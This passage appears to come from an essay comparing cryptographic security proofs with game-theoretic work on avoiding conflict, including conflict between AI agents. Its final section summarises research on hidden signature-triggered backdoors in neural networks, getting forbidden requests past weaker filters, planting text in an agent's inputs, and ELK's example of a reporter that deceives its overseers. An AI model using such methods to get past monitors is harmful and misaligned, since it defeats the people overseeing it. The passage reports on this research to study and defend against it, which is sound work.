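Cryptography can also help self-interested players reach better outcomes. In one of Katz's games, two players can each yield or insist. Both get 2 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. When both choose at random, each averages 1.5. A trusted mediator could raise the average to 2 by tossing a coin to decide who yields. Neither player would gain by disobeying. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 that two players can replace a mediator with a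 cryptographic protocol. If one player learns the result first and then quits the protocol, the other takes whichever action hurts the quitter most.

In some games that punishment also hurts the player who carries it out, so the threat may be empty. Gradwohl and colleagues gave a protocol that avoids empty threats. It works when the mediator chooses only among Nash equilibria and no other mixture of Nash equilibria is better for both players, as in the coin toss.

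Negligible probabilities are also a problem. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that a player can always try to guess a key while otherwise following the protocol. If guessing has no downside, it slightly raises the player's expected payoff, so following the protocol isn't exactly a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring small gains doesn't fully solve this, because a guess that succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and wins a prize of 2¹³⁰ adds 4 to the expected payoff.

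Their *pseudo-Nash equilibrium* compares the average payoffs a player would see over a feasible number of plays, in which such a guess would almost certainly never succeed. It coincides with Nash equilibrium in ordinary games with fixed, bounded payoffs. They also prove that an equilibrium found by treating the cryptography as perfect becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces the ideal version, so a game theorist can ignore the cryptographic details. The concept relies on its own assumption about behaviour, since a player who maximised expected payoff would try to win the prize.

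The theorem covers protocols that depend on what Psomas and colleagues call state-of-the-world assumptions, such as the hardness of a problem. It can't cover protocols that need most participants to be honest, because assuming honesty means assuming the behaviour that an equilibrium is supposed to predict.

### The price of stronger results

Rational cryptography gets its extra results by making assumptions about motives. Badertscher and colleagues note that if a protocol must be secure for every payoff function, rational security becomes the same as security against malicious attackers. The old impossibility results then apply again, as in Asharov and Lindell's argument about fairness.

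These premises are harder to test than the assumption that factoring is hard, because no public contest can reveal what an opponent would do for a larger prize. Designers can also misjudge how people will interpret an incentive. *SoK* describes a nursery that began fining parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later, and they kept doing so after the nursery dropped the fine.

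However, the premises don't always have to be precise, because most of Garay and colleagues' results need only bounds on the attacker's payoffs. In the example with ten parties, the designer only needs to know that the parties' data is worth less than 15 to an attacker. A critic can dispute that bound by identifying someone who would pay more for the data.

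## Theorems about conflict that state their assumptions

Like security proofs, some theorems about conflict establish that a conclusion holds if certain assumptions do, and they don't depend on working out how the opponents think. One result from political science is that for any war between rational parties, there was a settlement both would have preferred, so an explanation of the war has to include what kept them from reaching it. Another, from game theory, is that one way of settling a dispute leaves nobody worse off than a second way would, provided that the parties' behaviour in the two cases is related in a stated way.

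### The settlement that both sides prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fight over a territory when they could agree beforehand on the division the war would produce and avoid the losses from fighting.

In his model, states A and B dispute a territory of size 1. A settlement *x* gives A the share *x* and B the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount *c*_A and B an amount *c*_B, measured in the same units as the territory. (A state that cares little about the territory therefore has a high cost of war, even if it would suffer little damage.)

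On average, war is worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. A prefers a settlement if *x* is above *p* − *c*_A. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is above 1 − *p* − *c*_B, which means that *x* is below *p* + *c*_B. The *bargaining range* is therefore

[*p* − *c*_A, *p* + *c*_B].

Both states prefer every settlement inside the bargaining range to war, and at each end of the range one state is indifferent between settling and fighting. The range's width is the sum of the two states' costs of war, *c*_A + *c*_B, so the range exists whenever war is costly to at least one of them.

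If *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A settlement at 0.6 gives each side 0.1 more than it expects from fighting.

Besides rationality, the result assumes that the states recognise that there is one true value of *p*, even if they estimate it differently, and that they can divide the territory as finely as they like. It also assumes that they aren't too fond of gambling. Suppose A values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the territory is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now accepts only shares above 0.707. B refuses to give up more than 0.7, so no settlement exists that both prefer to war. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences and names Hitler as a possible exception.

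If two rational states meet these conditions and still fight, something must have stopped them from finding a settlement or relying on it. Fearon considers three possibilities: private information the states have reason to misrepresent, an inability to commit to the settlement, and an issue they cannot divide.

### Private information

Two states may both be optimistic about a war. If A expects to win with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8, war seems worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, and no division of the territory satisfies both. But rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement means at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. They could resolve it by sharing what they know. Private information can therefore explain a war only if the states also have a reason to hide it or lie about it.

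Suppose A and B are bargaining to avoid a war. A knows that its chance of winning, *p*, is 0.6, but is unsure what war would cost B. The cost is 0.1 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise A gets its expected payoff from war, 0.5. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Because this is more than 0.7, A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

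B would like to tell A when war would do it little harm, but it would say the same if war would do it great harm, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved that mere announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A doesn't choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something it would avoid if it were less willing to fight, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself make war more likely.

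He illustrates the problem with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Japan couldn't announce this because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

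### Promises that a state will not keep

States can also fight when they know everything about each other. Suppose the territory is worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Holding all of it for ever is then worth 10. A wins a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.8 from the next period onwards, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and A can expect 5. A permanent 60:40 split would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, so both prefer it. But once A has grown stronger, it can expect 7 from a war and will no longer settle for 6. It will demand 90 per cent of the territory, which leaves B just willing to accept. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, B gets only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in total, so B attacks while it still has a good chance. In general, a declining state attacks if

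δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*_B(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances now and later, and δ is the weight on the next period. The declining state isn't afraid that A will attack it later. It attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept.

A first-strike advantage can have a similar effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does, with costs of 0.1 as before. A needs a share of more than 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B refrains only if A's share is below 0.55. Both sides still prefer some divisions to war, but under each of these at least one side gains by attacking by surprise. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars this directly, and more often narrow the range of peaceful divisions and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

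### Issues that cannot be divided

If the states can't split the territory, only *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are possible, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. But they could hold a lottery that gives A the whole territory with probability 0.6. On average A would get 0.6 and B would get 0.4, without a war. They could also compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He finds indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations. A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so an apparently indivisible issue may be a commitment problem.

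### How far the argument resembles a reduction

For any war that meets its conditions, Fearon's argument gives a settlement, *x* = *p*, that both sides would have preferred, much as a reduction turns any successful attack into a solution to a hard problem. The argument doesn't depend on how the leaders think, as long as they are rational in the stated sense.

The argument is much less reassuring than a reduction, though. Cryptographers have good evidence that factoring large numbers is hard, but nobody has good evidence that rivals lack secrets or can trust each other's promises. Fearon accepts that private information and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.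 The theorem therefore helps people diagnose conflicts and see what a remedy would have to change, but it doesn't predict peace.

Even when a range of settlements exists, the states may fail to agree on one. Suppose A and B announce their demands at the same time and fight if the demands are incompatible. A demands 0.68 and B demands 0.48. Each demand lies within the range, but together they exceed 1. The states therefore fight because each misjudged what the other would demand, even though neither has private information about its strength or costs. Fearon's model avoids this problem by letting A make a single offer that B can only accept or reject.

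### AI systems that can read each other's code

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws on international relations, game theory and machine learning. Both of Fearon's main explanations could apply to such systems. A system whose abilities are about to grow would find it hard to credibly promise restraint afterwards, and its developers might hide what it can do. But software may allow remedies that governments lack, because a program could show a rival its code, which determines what it will do.

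Game theorists study this possibility with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the arms race from the first section, each system gets 5 if both refrain and 2 if both arm, but arming is the better choice whatever the other does. Suppose each player submits a program that refrains if the other program is identical to itself and arms otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then arm, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the early constructions of this type brittle because they depend on exact matches between programs.

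That trick doesn't deal with private information. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2023 that *conditional disclosure* can sustain efficient outcomes even when players have private information. A player using it reveals its information only if the other player's commitments meet certain conditions.

Suppose B has a battle plan that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, but only while A doesn't know about it. War costs each side 0.1. A thinks its own chance is 0.6 and demands 0.65 of the territory. B fights, because war is worth 0.5 to it and the offer only 0.35. If B revealed the plan to prove its strength, the plan would stop working. Yet both would be better off with a settlement that gave A 0.4, since war is actually worth 0.3 to A. B can get this settlement if it reveals the plan only to a program that has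 already bound itself to divide the territory according to the true odds and not to exploit what it learns, an option Japan did not have in 1904.

For this to produce peace, B's evidence has to be checkable, and A's program has to control everything A does, including through any other copies or forces it has. The players also have to choose the peaceful equilibrium, which nothing forces them to do. In the arms race, two programs that always arm, whatever code they read, are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium in this way, however much of each other's code they can see.

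### Improving a game without predicting it

Even players who can make binding agreements may fail to reach one because they disagree about what would happen without one. In a game of Chicken, each player can Dare or Swerve. If each is confident that the other will swerve, both expect to win, and neither will accept a compromise. They may also pretend to be confident in order to get better terms.

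A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this disagreement. It is a change of game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have been played. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, generalise an approach they introduced in 2022. They think that predicting which equilibrium players will choose is an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem, so they look for conclusions that don't depend on solving it.

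Their arguments use *outcome correspondences*, claims that link how one game would be played to how another would be played. Let Π stand for the players' way of playing, which nobody needs to know, so that Π(*G*) is the outcome of game *G*. An outcome correspondence Φ lists, for each outcome of *G*, the outcomes of a second game *G*′ that could go with it. The claim is that

Π(*G*′) is in Φ(Π(*G*)).

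To derive such claims, Oesterheld and Conitzer rely mainly on two behavioural assumptions:

1. Players never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game doesn't change how they play.
2. Players make corresponding choices in two isomorphic games that have no dominated actions.

Two games are *isomorphic* if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs in the second game equal *m* times the matching payoffs in the first, plus *b*. Both *m* and *b* can differ between players, but *m* must be positive. The change is like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it preserves each player's ranking of outcomes and of gambles.

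### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which player 2 has an extra action, Concede. In each payoff pair, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | 2 Dares | 2 Swerves | 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| 1 Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives player 2 nothing, while swerving gives it 1 or 3. By the first assumption, player 2 therefore never concedes, and the two play ordinary Chicken. They miss the largest combined payoff, which is 8 if player 2 concedes and at most 6 otherwise.

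The players can use that opportunity by playing a *token game*. Each secretly writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words matter only because the players have already bound themselves to specific actions and payments for each result.

| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
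| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both Dare with probability 5/12, both Swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 1 Dares, 2 Concedes, 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 Dares, 2 Concedes, 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1 Dares, 2 Concedes, 1 pays 4 |

The token game replaces every payoff *v* in Chicken with 0.5*v* + 2.5, so it is isomorphic to Chicken. By the second assumption, the players therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game. In each row, neither player does worse than before and at least one does better.

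This argument doesn't rely on any forecast. A player who was sure of winning 5 still gets 5, and one who expected to be the only one to swerve gets 3 instead of 1. If both expected to win, they were heading for a clash, which now does them much less harm. A fixed agreement couldn't satisfy two players who each expect 5, because that would take a total of 10 and the two never get more than 8 between them.

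The players have to leave the clash in place, although they could easily avoid it. If they agreed that two Dare tokens would also lead to 4, 4, writing "Dare" would be better than writing "Swerve" whatever the other player wrote, so both would write it and get 4. A player who had expected to win 5 would then refuse to take part. The threat of a bad outcome partly determines how Chicken is played, so the token game has to keep a milder form of that threat.

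This argument also resembles a reduction. It treats Π as a black box, as a reduction treats the attacker, and proves something about every Π that satisfies the two assumptions. But a reduction works for every efficient attacker, while some possible players don't satisfy these assumptions.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Players might choose dominated actions. Two AI systems running the same program could each reason that the other will make the same choice. They would then both refrain in the arms race, even though refraining is strictly dominated. In Chicken with Concede, player 2 might have conceded out of fear. Player 1 would then have received 8 in the original game but can get at most 5 in the token game, so the change is not safe for player 1.

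The assumption about isomorphic games fails if players respond to the size of the stakes or to the names of the actions. In the standard theory, halving all payoffs does not change a game's equilibria. Chicken and the token game both have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. But a real player might be bolder when a clash means losing 2 instead of 9. If both players would have swerved in Chicken but both write "Dare" in the token game, each gets −2 instead of 3. Researchers have begun to test the behavioural assumptions on AI models, as the next section describes.

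The players also have to know each other's payoffs to check that the two games match. Each may have reason to misreport its own, which is Fearon's problem of private information. His commitment problem also remains. If player 2 writes "Dare" and player 1 writes "Swerve", player 2 has to concede and rely on player 1 to hand over 5 of the 8 that player 1 has just gained. Safe Pareto improvements therefore help players who have overcome Fearon's two main obstacles by other means but disagree about what would happen without a deal.

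In the original 2022 scheme, players gave their representatives a false set of payoffs to pursue, and a rival would have to see inside a representative's reasoning to check that it was pursuing them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked instead for commitments that outsiders can check by watching what the players do, so that courts or the risk to the players' reputations can enforce them. Token games meet this condition if any lottery uses randomness that everyone can verify.

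Their main example doesn't need payments. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by announcement. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets −10. They could also claim the whole seaway, including each other's waters, but that action is dominated. If both claimed everything, one by navy and one by announcement, the payoffs would be 8 and −1, a higher total than any default outcome. The countries can therefore use lotteries over these outcomes to raise each payoff from *v* to 0.6*v* + 2. To produce 5 and 2, for instance, they give the first country the 8 with probability 2/3 and the second country the 8 with probability 1/3. (The table in the paper has −5.5 for a clash of navies, which doesn't fit the formula. The correct value is −4, and the countries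 can produce it by tossing a coin between two announcements and two navies.)

### Agreeing on one improvement

A game often has several safe Pareto improvements, and the players have to agree on one. In Chicken with Concede, they could raise each player's payoff from a clash to −2, or they could add 1 to every payoff. With the second option, the winner of a one-sided contest would get 6, the loser would get 2, and each player would get −8 from a clash. A player who expects to win prefers this option because it gives 6 instead of 5, while one who fears a clash prefers the first. Forecasts therefore matter again when players choose between improvements, although both options are better than no agreement.

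*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for players who have forecasts and whose programs can read each other. Each program contains a default plan and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. Each program first computes the outcome that the two default plans would produce. If both rules give the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their default plans.

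In one of their examples, two assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first principal 3 and the second 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. With renegotiation, both can insist by default and still end up in slot 3. The same method could apply to Fearon's states, which could instruct their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war they would otherwise fight.

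A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. If an opponent knows that a clash will lead to slot 3 instead of no meeting, it has less reason to give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under this assumption, opponents treat a program that can renegotiate exactly as they would treat its default plan, unless the two programs agree on an improvement. If players also renegotiate whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, each prefers to use some program that can renegotiate.

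Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers to accept at least any improvement up to the point where everyone gets their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game that payoff is 1 each, so the assistants avoid missing the meeting without having to agree beforehand on which improvement is fair. The theory can't guarantee more, because players with optimistic enough beliefs may still fail to improve on that point.

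The premise about punishment is plausible for opponents who have no reason to care about a rule that never affects them. It's less plausible for an opponent who wants a reputation for toughness, or who designs a program to concede only to rivals that cannot renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the programs can read each other exactly and verify that a rival has the required structure.

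### Working out whether a change is safe

One can check a safe Pareto improvement by hand when there are only two or three games. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how hard this is for a computer given a longer list of games and a set of outcome correspondences between them. To show that a change is not safe, one only needs to find a way of playing all the games that satisfies every assumption but makes somebody worse off, and such a counterexample is quick to check. Proving that the change is safe requires ruling out every possible counterexample, and their number grows exponentially with the number of games.

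They proved that the problem is co-NP-complete for arbitrary assumptions, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP. This remains true if the list of assumptions includes the two standard ones and the players care only about Pareto improvements.

The natural shortcut is to combine correspondences a few at a time. If the outcome of game 1 determines the outcome of game 2, which determines the outcome of game 3, then one can link game 1 directly to game 3. Rules like this are fast but can miss valid conclusions. Suppose three games each end in *a*, *b* or *c*, with no two outcomes the same. A fourth game ends in *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and its outcome differs from those of the other three. The fourth game must end in *d*, because the first three already cover *a*, *b* and *c*. But a rule that considers only three games at a time cannot derive this, because any two of the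 first three games rule out only two of those outcomes for the fourth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer found a condition that prevents such cases. One has to be able to rank the outcomes of each game so that, whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The simple rules then find every valid conclusion, and they do so efficiently. (In the example, the correspondence between two of the first three games allows *a* with *b* and *b* with *a*. If *b* ranks above *a* in both games, the condition would require it to allow *b* with *b*, which it forbids. No other ranking avoids the problem.)

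Both standard assumptions meet this condition, as do two others that they consider. The first is that players reach a Nash equilibrium if the game has one without randomisation, which they find questionable when there are several equilibria. The second concerns games in which two players can both choose a risky action with a high reward or both play safe. If a change in payoffs only makes the risky action more attractive, players who would have chosen it before should still choose it.

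The hardness result therefore matters less than it first seems, because it depends on unusual assumptions about how games relate. A more serious limit is that the efficient method only derives what the assumptions imply, so it can't detect that one of them is false.

### How often improvements exist

To find out how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew every payoff independently from the range 0 to 1, removed dominated actions until none remained, and searched for several kinds of improvement. The table's final column leaves out games in which only one player could gain.

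| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which each player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Giving representatives different payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with payments between players | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

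Token games with payments did far better than anything else by the first measure, but in most of those cases only one player could benefit. This happens in a version of Chicken where player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for winning and player 2 cannot concede. The players can raise player 1's payoffs from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2, but no payments improve any of player 2's payoffs without making someone worse off elsewhere. Player 2 therefore loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to agree. If we count only games in which each player can gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than the older method with payments.

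If players are also assumed to avoid actions that are worse than some random mixture of other actions, the figure for token games with payments rises from 46.3 to 51.6 per cent. All these percentages are useful mainly for comparing the methods. Real disputes don't have independently random payoffs, so the figures are weak evidence of how many actual conflicts have a safe improvement. Payments also gave the players more to disagree about, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

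Ordinary Chicken, without Concede and with the original payoffs, has no improvement of this kind, because every outcome except a clash already gives the players the highest possible combined payoff, 6. For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell an outsider a security before they play. The players must pay its holder 24 if both write "Dare". If that happens, they choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total and pay the 24, which leaves them with −18 between them, the same as in a real clash. Both writing "Dare" is therefore as bad for them as before, but they keep the money from selling the security.

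A buyer who will collect 24 if the players clash, and who thinks that each player will dare with probability 1/6, should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share this, so each gains about 0.33 in every outcome. The method works in nearly every game whose combined payoff isn't fixed. It needs someone with a forecast, but the buyer has no other stake in the dispute and so has no reason to distort it. The players have to keep the price hidden until they have played, so that it doesn't affect what they expect of each other. The proof also assumes that the buyer can't influence the game, which would be hard to ensure in practice because the buyer has a motive to provoke a clash.

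## Whether the method carries over to conflict between AI systems

The theorems about conflict share the conditional form of a security proof, but cryptographers have other advantages that theorists of AI conflict share to a much lesser degree. Cryptographers have definitions that most of them accept, they design one side of the contest themselves, and they face an opponent whose interests are simply opposed to the user's. People attack their assumptions every day, and cryptographers who get worried can use a longer key.

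### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

Cryptographers needed a long time to define security. Semantic security came 35 years after Shannon's public account of perfect secrecy, and another 14 years passed before Bleichenbacher showed why the model should let the attacker request decryptions. The 1988 definition of a secure signature later turned out to miss duplicate-signature attacks. People found these gaps because they could easily build the schemes and break them. Definitions for AI systems may develop more slowly because experiments are harder to run, and the definitions may still be wrong when people start to rely on them. A nearly right definition could even do harm if it leads a developer to believe it is safe to go ahead.

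In his 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan described several attacks on the filters meant to control how AI models behave. He then pointed out that researchers had many attacks but still no definition of *alignment*, the property of having goals that match ours. MIRI expects this kind of definition to be much harder to find than a definition of security, because it involves a lot of philosophy.

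Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, have proposed a security game for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by, for instance, reading email and calling other software. Their adversary model is a set of switches. Separate switches let the attacker inspect the trained model, query it, tamper with its training data, or plant text in the material that the agent reads. The game runs as follows:

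1. The system trains on its data, which the attacker may alter if that switch is on.
2. The attacker uses whatever access it has, then chooses a request and, if allowed, the accompanying text.
3. The system answers.
4. The attacker wins if the answer is not valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless. Trivial wins don't count, such as training the system to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

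The attacker's advantage is its chance of winning minus the system's failure rate without an attack. If an agent normally gives invalid answers 5 per cent of the time and 30 per cent under attack, the advantage is 0.25.

Using this definition, Villa and colleagues prove that a developer can build a secure system from one part that proposes answers and another that filters them, if each part is secure by its own criterion. Writing definitions down is also useful because it exposes conflicts. They prove that a common standard for hiding training data conflicts with usefulness, since a classifier that meets it can't tell cats from dogs.

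But this game has no automatic way to decide who won. In the indistinguishability game, the challenger compares two bits. Here someone has to judge whether an answer is valid, and Villa and colleagues state that no program can do this. For example, an agent asked about the user's next meeting might reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. A public contest on these terms would need human judges, who would have trouble judging answers from a system cleverer than they are. The game also sets an attacker against a single system, so it doesn't describe two systems that each try to get something from the other.

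Conflict is easier to define than alignment, at least once the players' payoffs are given. A war that both sides would have preferred to avoid is a bad outcome, whatever one thinks of their goals. The lack of a definition of alignment is therefore less of an obstacle here, but specifying the payoffs becomes a problem, because a trained neural network doesn't come with a list of them.

### Controlling one side, or neither

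In ElGamal encryption, the receiver picks her secret exponent at random because the designer wrote her software to do so. Someone studying conflict between AI systems that other people will build has no such influence over either side.

A developer is better placed, since it can at least train its own system. One proposal that needs only one side to change is the *surrogate goal*, a kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out that threat. This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way, so Bob's engineers have to build in what was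 previously an assumption about the players.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether engineers can meet this requirement with language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or else it will spread rumours about him (or burn its own money). Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Retraining the model worked best, and a three-step procedure came a close second:

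1. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, in a separate conversation.
3. In a third conversation, which need not mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

If the first two steps make no mistakes, the agent gives in to both threats equally often, because the last conversation is the same in both cases. This is close to a cryptographer's approach, since the result follows from the design and doesn't require predicting how the model thinks. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for retraining.

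The experiment also shows how limited a developer's control can be. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions against it. One pointless threat in the final test was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. It is hard to say what payoffs a model has if it gives in to such threats. However, the models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may be more sensible.

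Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burning. She might want to test it first, but a result from cryptography shows that testing can fail. Vaikuntanathan describes how a developer can put a *backdoor* in a neural network by adding a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Anyone who triggered the backdoor by querying the network would have forged a signature, so Alice could query it for years without finding the backdoor. She could spot the circuit if she could read the network's code. It is an open question whether a developer could hide a backdoor in a classifier from someone with full access. Program games assume that the players can read each other's code, and this result shows that testing can't replace reading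 the code.

A developer may be unable to police even its own system if the system is more capable than its monitors. Vaikuntanathan cites a 2025 result that a user can get forbidden requests past any filter that has less computing power than the model. The method uses puzzles that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

### Preparing for every possible opponent

Cryptographers can prepare for every efficient attacker, whatever its motives, because the user only needs the attacker to fail. In Chicken, the same approach guarantees very little. A player who wants a guarantee against every possible opponent has to swerve, which yields at least 1. Randomising doesn't help, because a player who dares with probability *q* gets only 1 − 10*q* on average against an opponent who always dares. Likewise, in Fearon's example, A can secure 0.5 and B can secure 0.3 by going to war. The two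 sides would bargain over the remaining 0.2, and worst-case reasoning doesn't determine how they should divide it.

The token game raises the payoff a player can guarantee. As long as both players keep the agreement, a player who writes "Swerve" gets at least 3, whatever the other player writes. But this guarantee won't persuade someone who expects to win 5 in ordinary Chicken to play the token game instead.

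Theorists can narrow the range of opponents they consider, as cryptographers do when they exclude attackers with unlimited computing power. The two behavioural assumptions behind safe Pareto improvements also narrow the range, but they are riskier than a limit on computing power. Every physical machine has limited computing power, whereas an AI system can violate a behavioural assumption just by behaving unusually.

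### A builder and a breaker

AI safety researchers have also applied worst-case reasoning to problems with only one AI system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the approach used at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A "builder" proposes a method for training an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. Unless the builder can argue that the situation is incoherent, the builder needs a new proposal, however unlikely the situation is.

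Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose prediction looks best. Some actions would leave the diamond stolen and the camera showing a fake. The system must in some sense know this, since it predicts the picture correctly, so the builder wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the system knows.

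1. The builder trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. That gives perfect answers in training and wrong ones whenever the camera deceives people.
2. The builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and record what really happened. The breaker imagines a reporter that checks for every trick a human could think of, but misses one that relies on physics unknown to humans.
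3. The builder gives people AI assistants that help them learn the missing science. The breaker replies that ordinary training may find such knowledge with far less computing than it takes to explain it to anyone.
4. The builder searches directly for the best model of the world that people could use. The breaker suggests that the best model may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

The breaker wins a round only by showing that the system understood the question and gave a plainly wrong answer that it knew was wrong. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with no time to replace it. They also think they can discard bad ideas faster with simple imaginary cases than with experiments.

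This method resembles cryptographic practice but doesn't end in a proof. Early work in modern cryptography was similar, in that people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions. But a story about the world is harder to make precise than an attack on a cipher, because nobody can specify every detail. The method is also limited to failures the breaker can imagine, while a security proof doesn't depend on anyone imagining the attack.

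People have used RSA to argue both for and against seeking guarantees of this kind. Sceptics point out that security engineers don't look for solutions that make failure impossible, and that even RSA depends on an unproved belief that factoring large numbers is hard. They add that encryption is a small part of security, since somebody still has to keep the private keys private, and that theory explains less about neural networks than about ciphers. Defenders reply that cryptographers got good results by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions.

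Both sides describe RSA correctly. Its guarantee is conditional, but the condition is a short statement about whole numbers that anyone can try to refute. The rounds above made the problem more precise and ruled out several bad solutions, but they didn't produce an assumption like that. The sceptics have a point about the state of the theory in 2021, but that doesn't mean the search was a mistake.

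### The same game in different words

Experimenters can test premises about future AI systems only on existing models. Still, the premise that players make matching choices in isomorphic games is unusually easy to test, because experimenters only have to rescale the payoffs or rename the actions and check whether the model still makes the matching choice.

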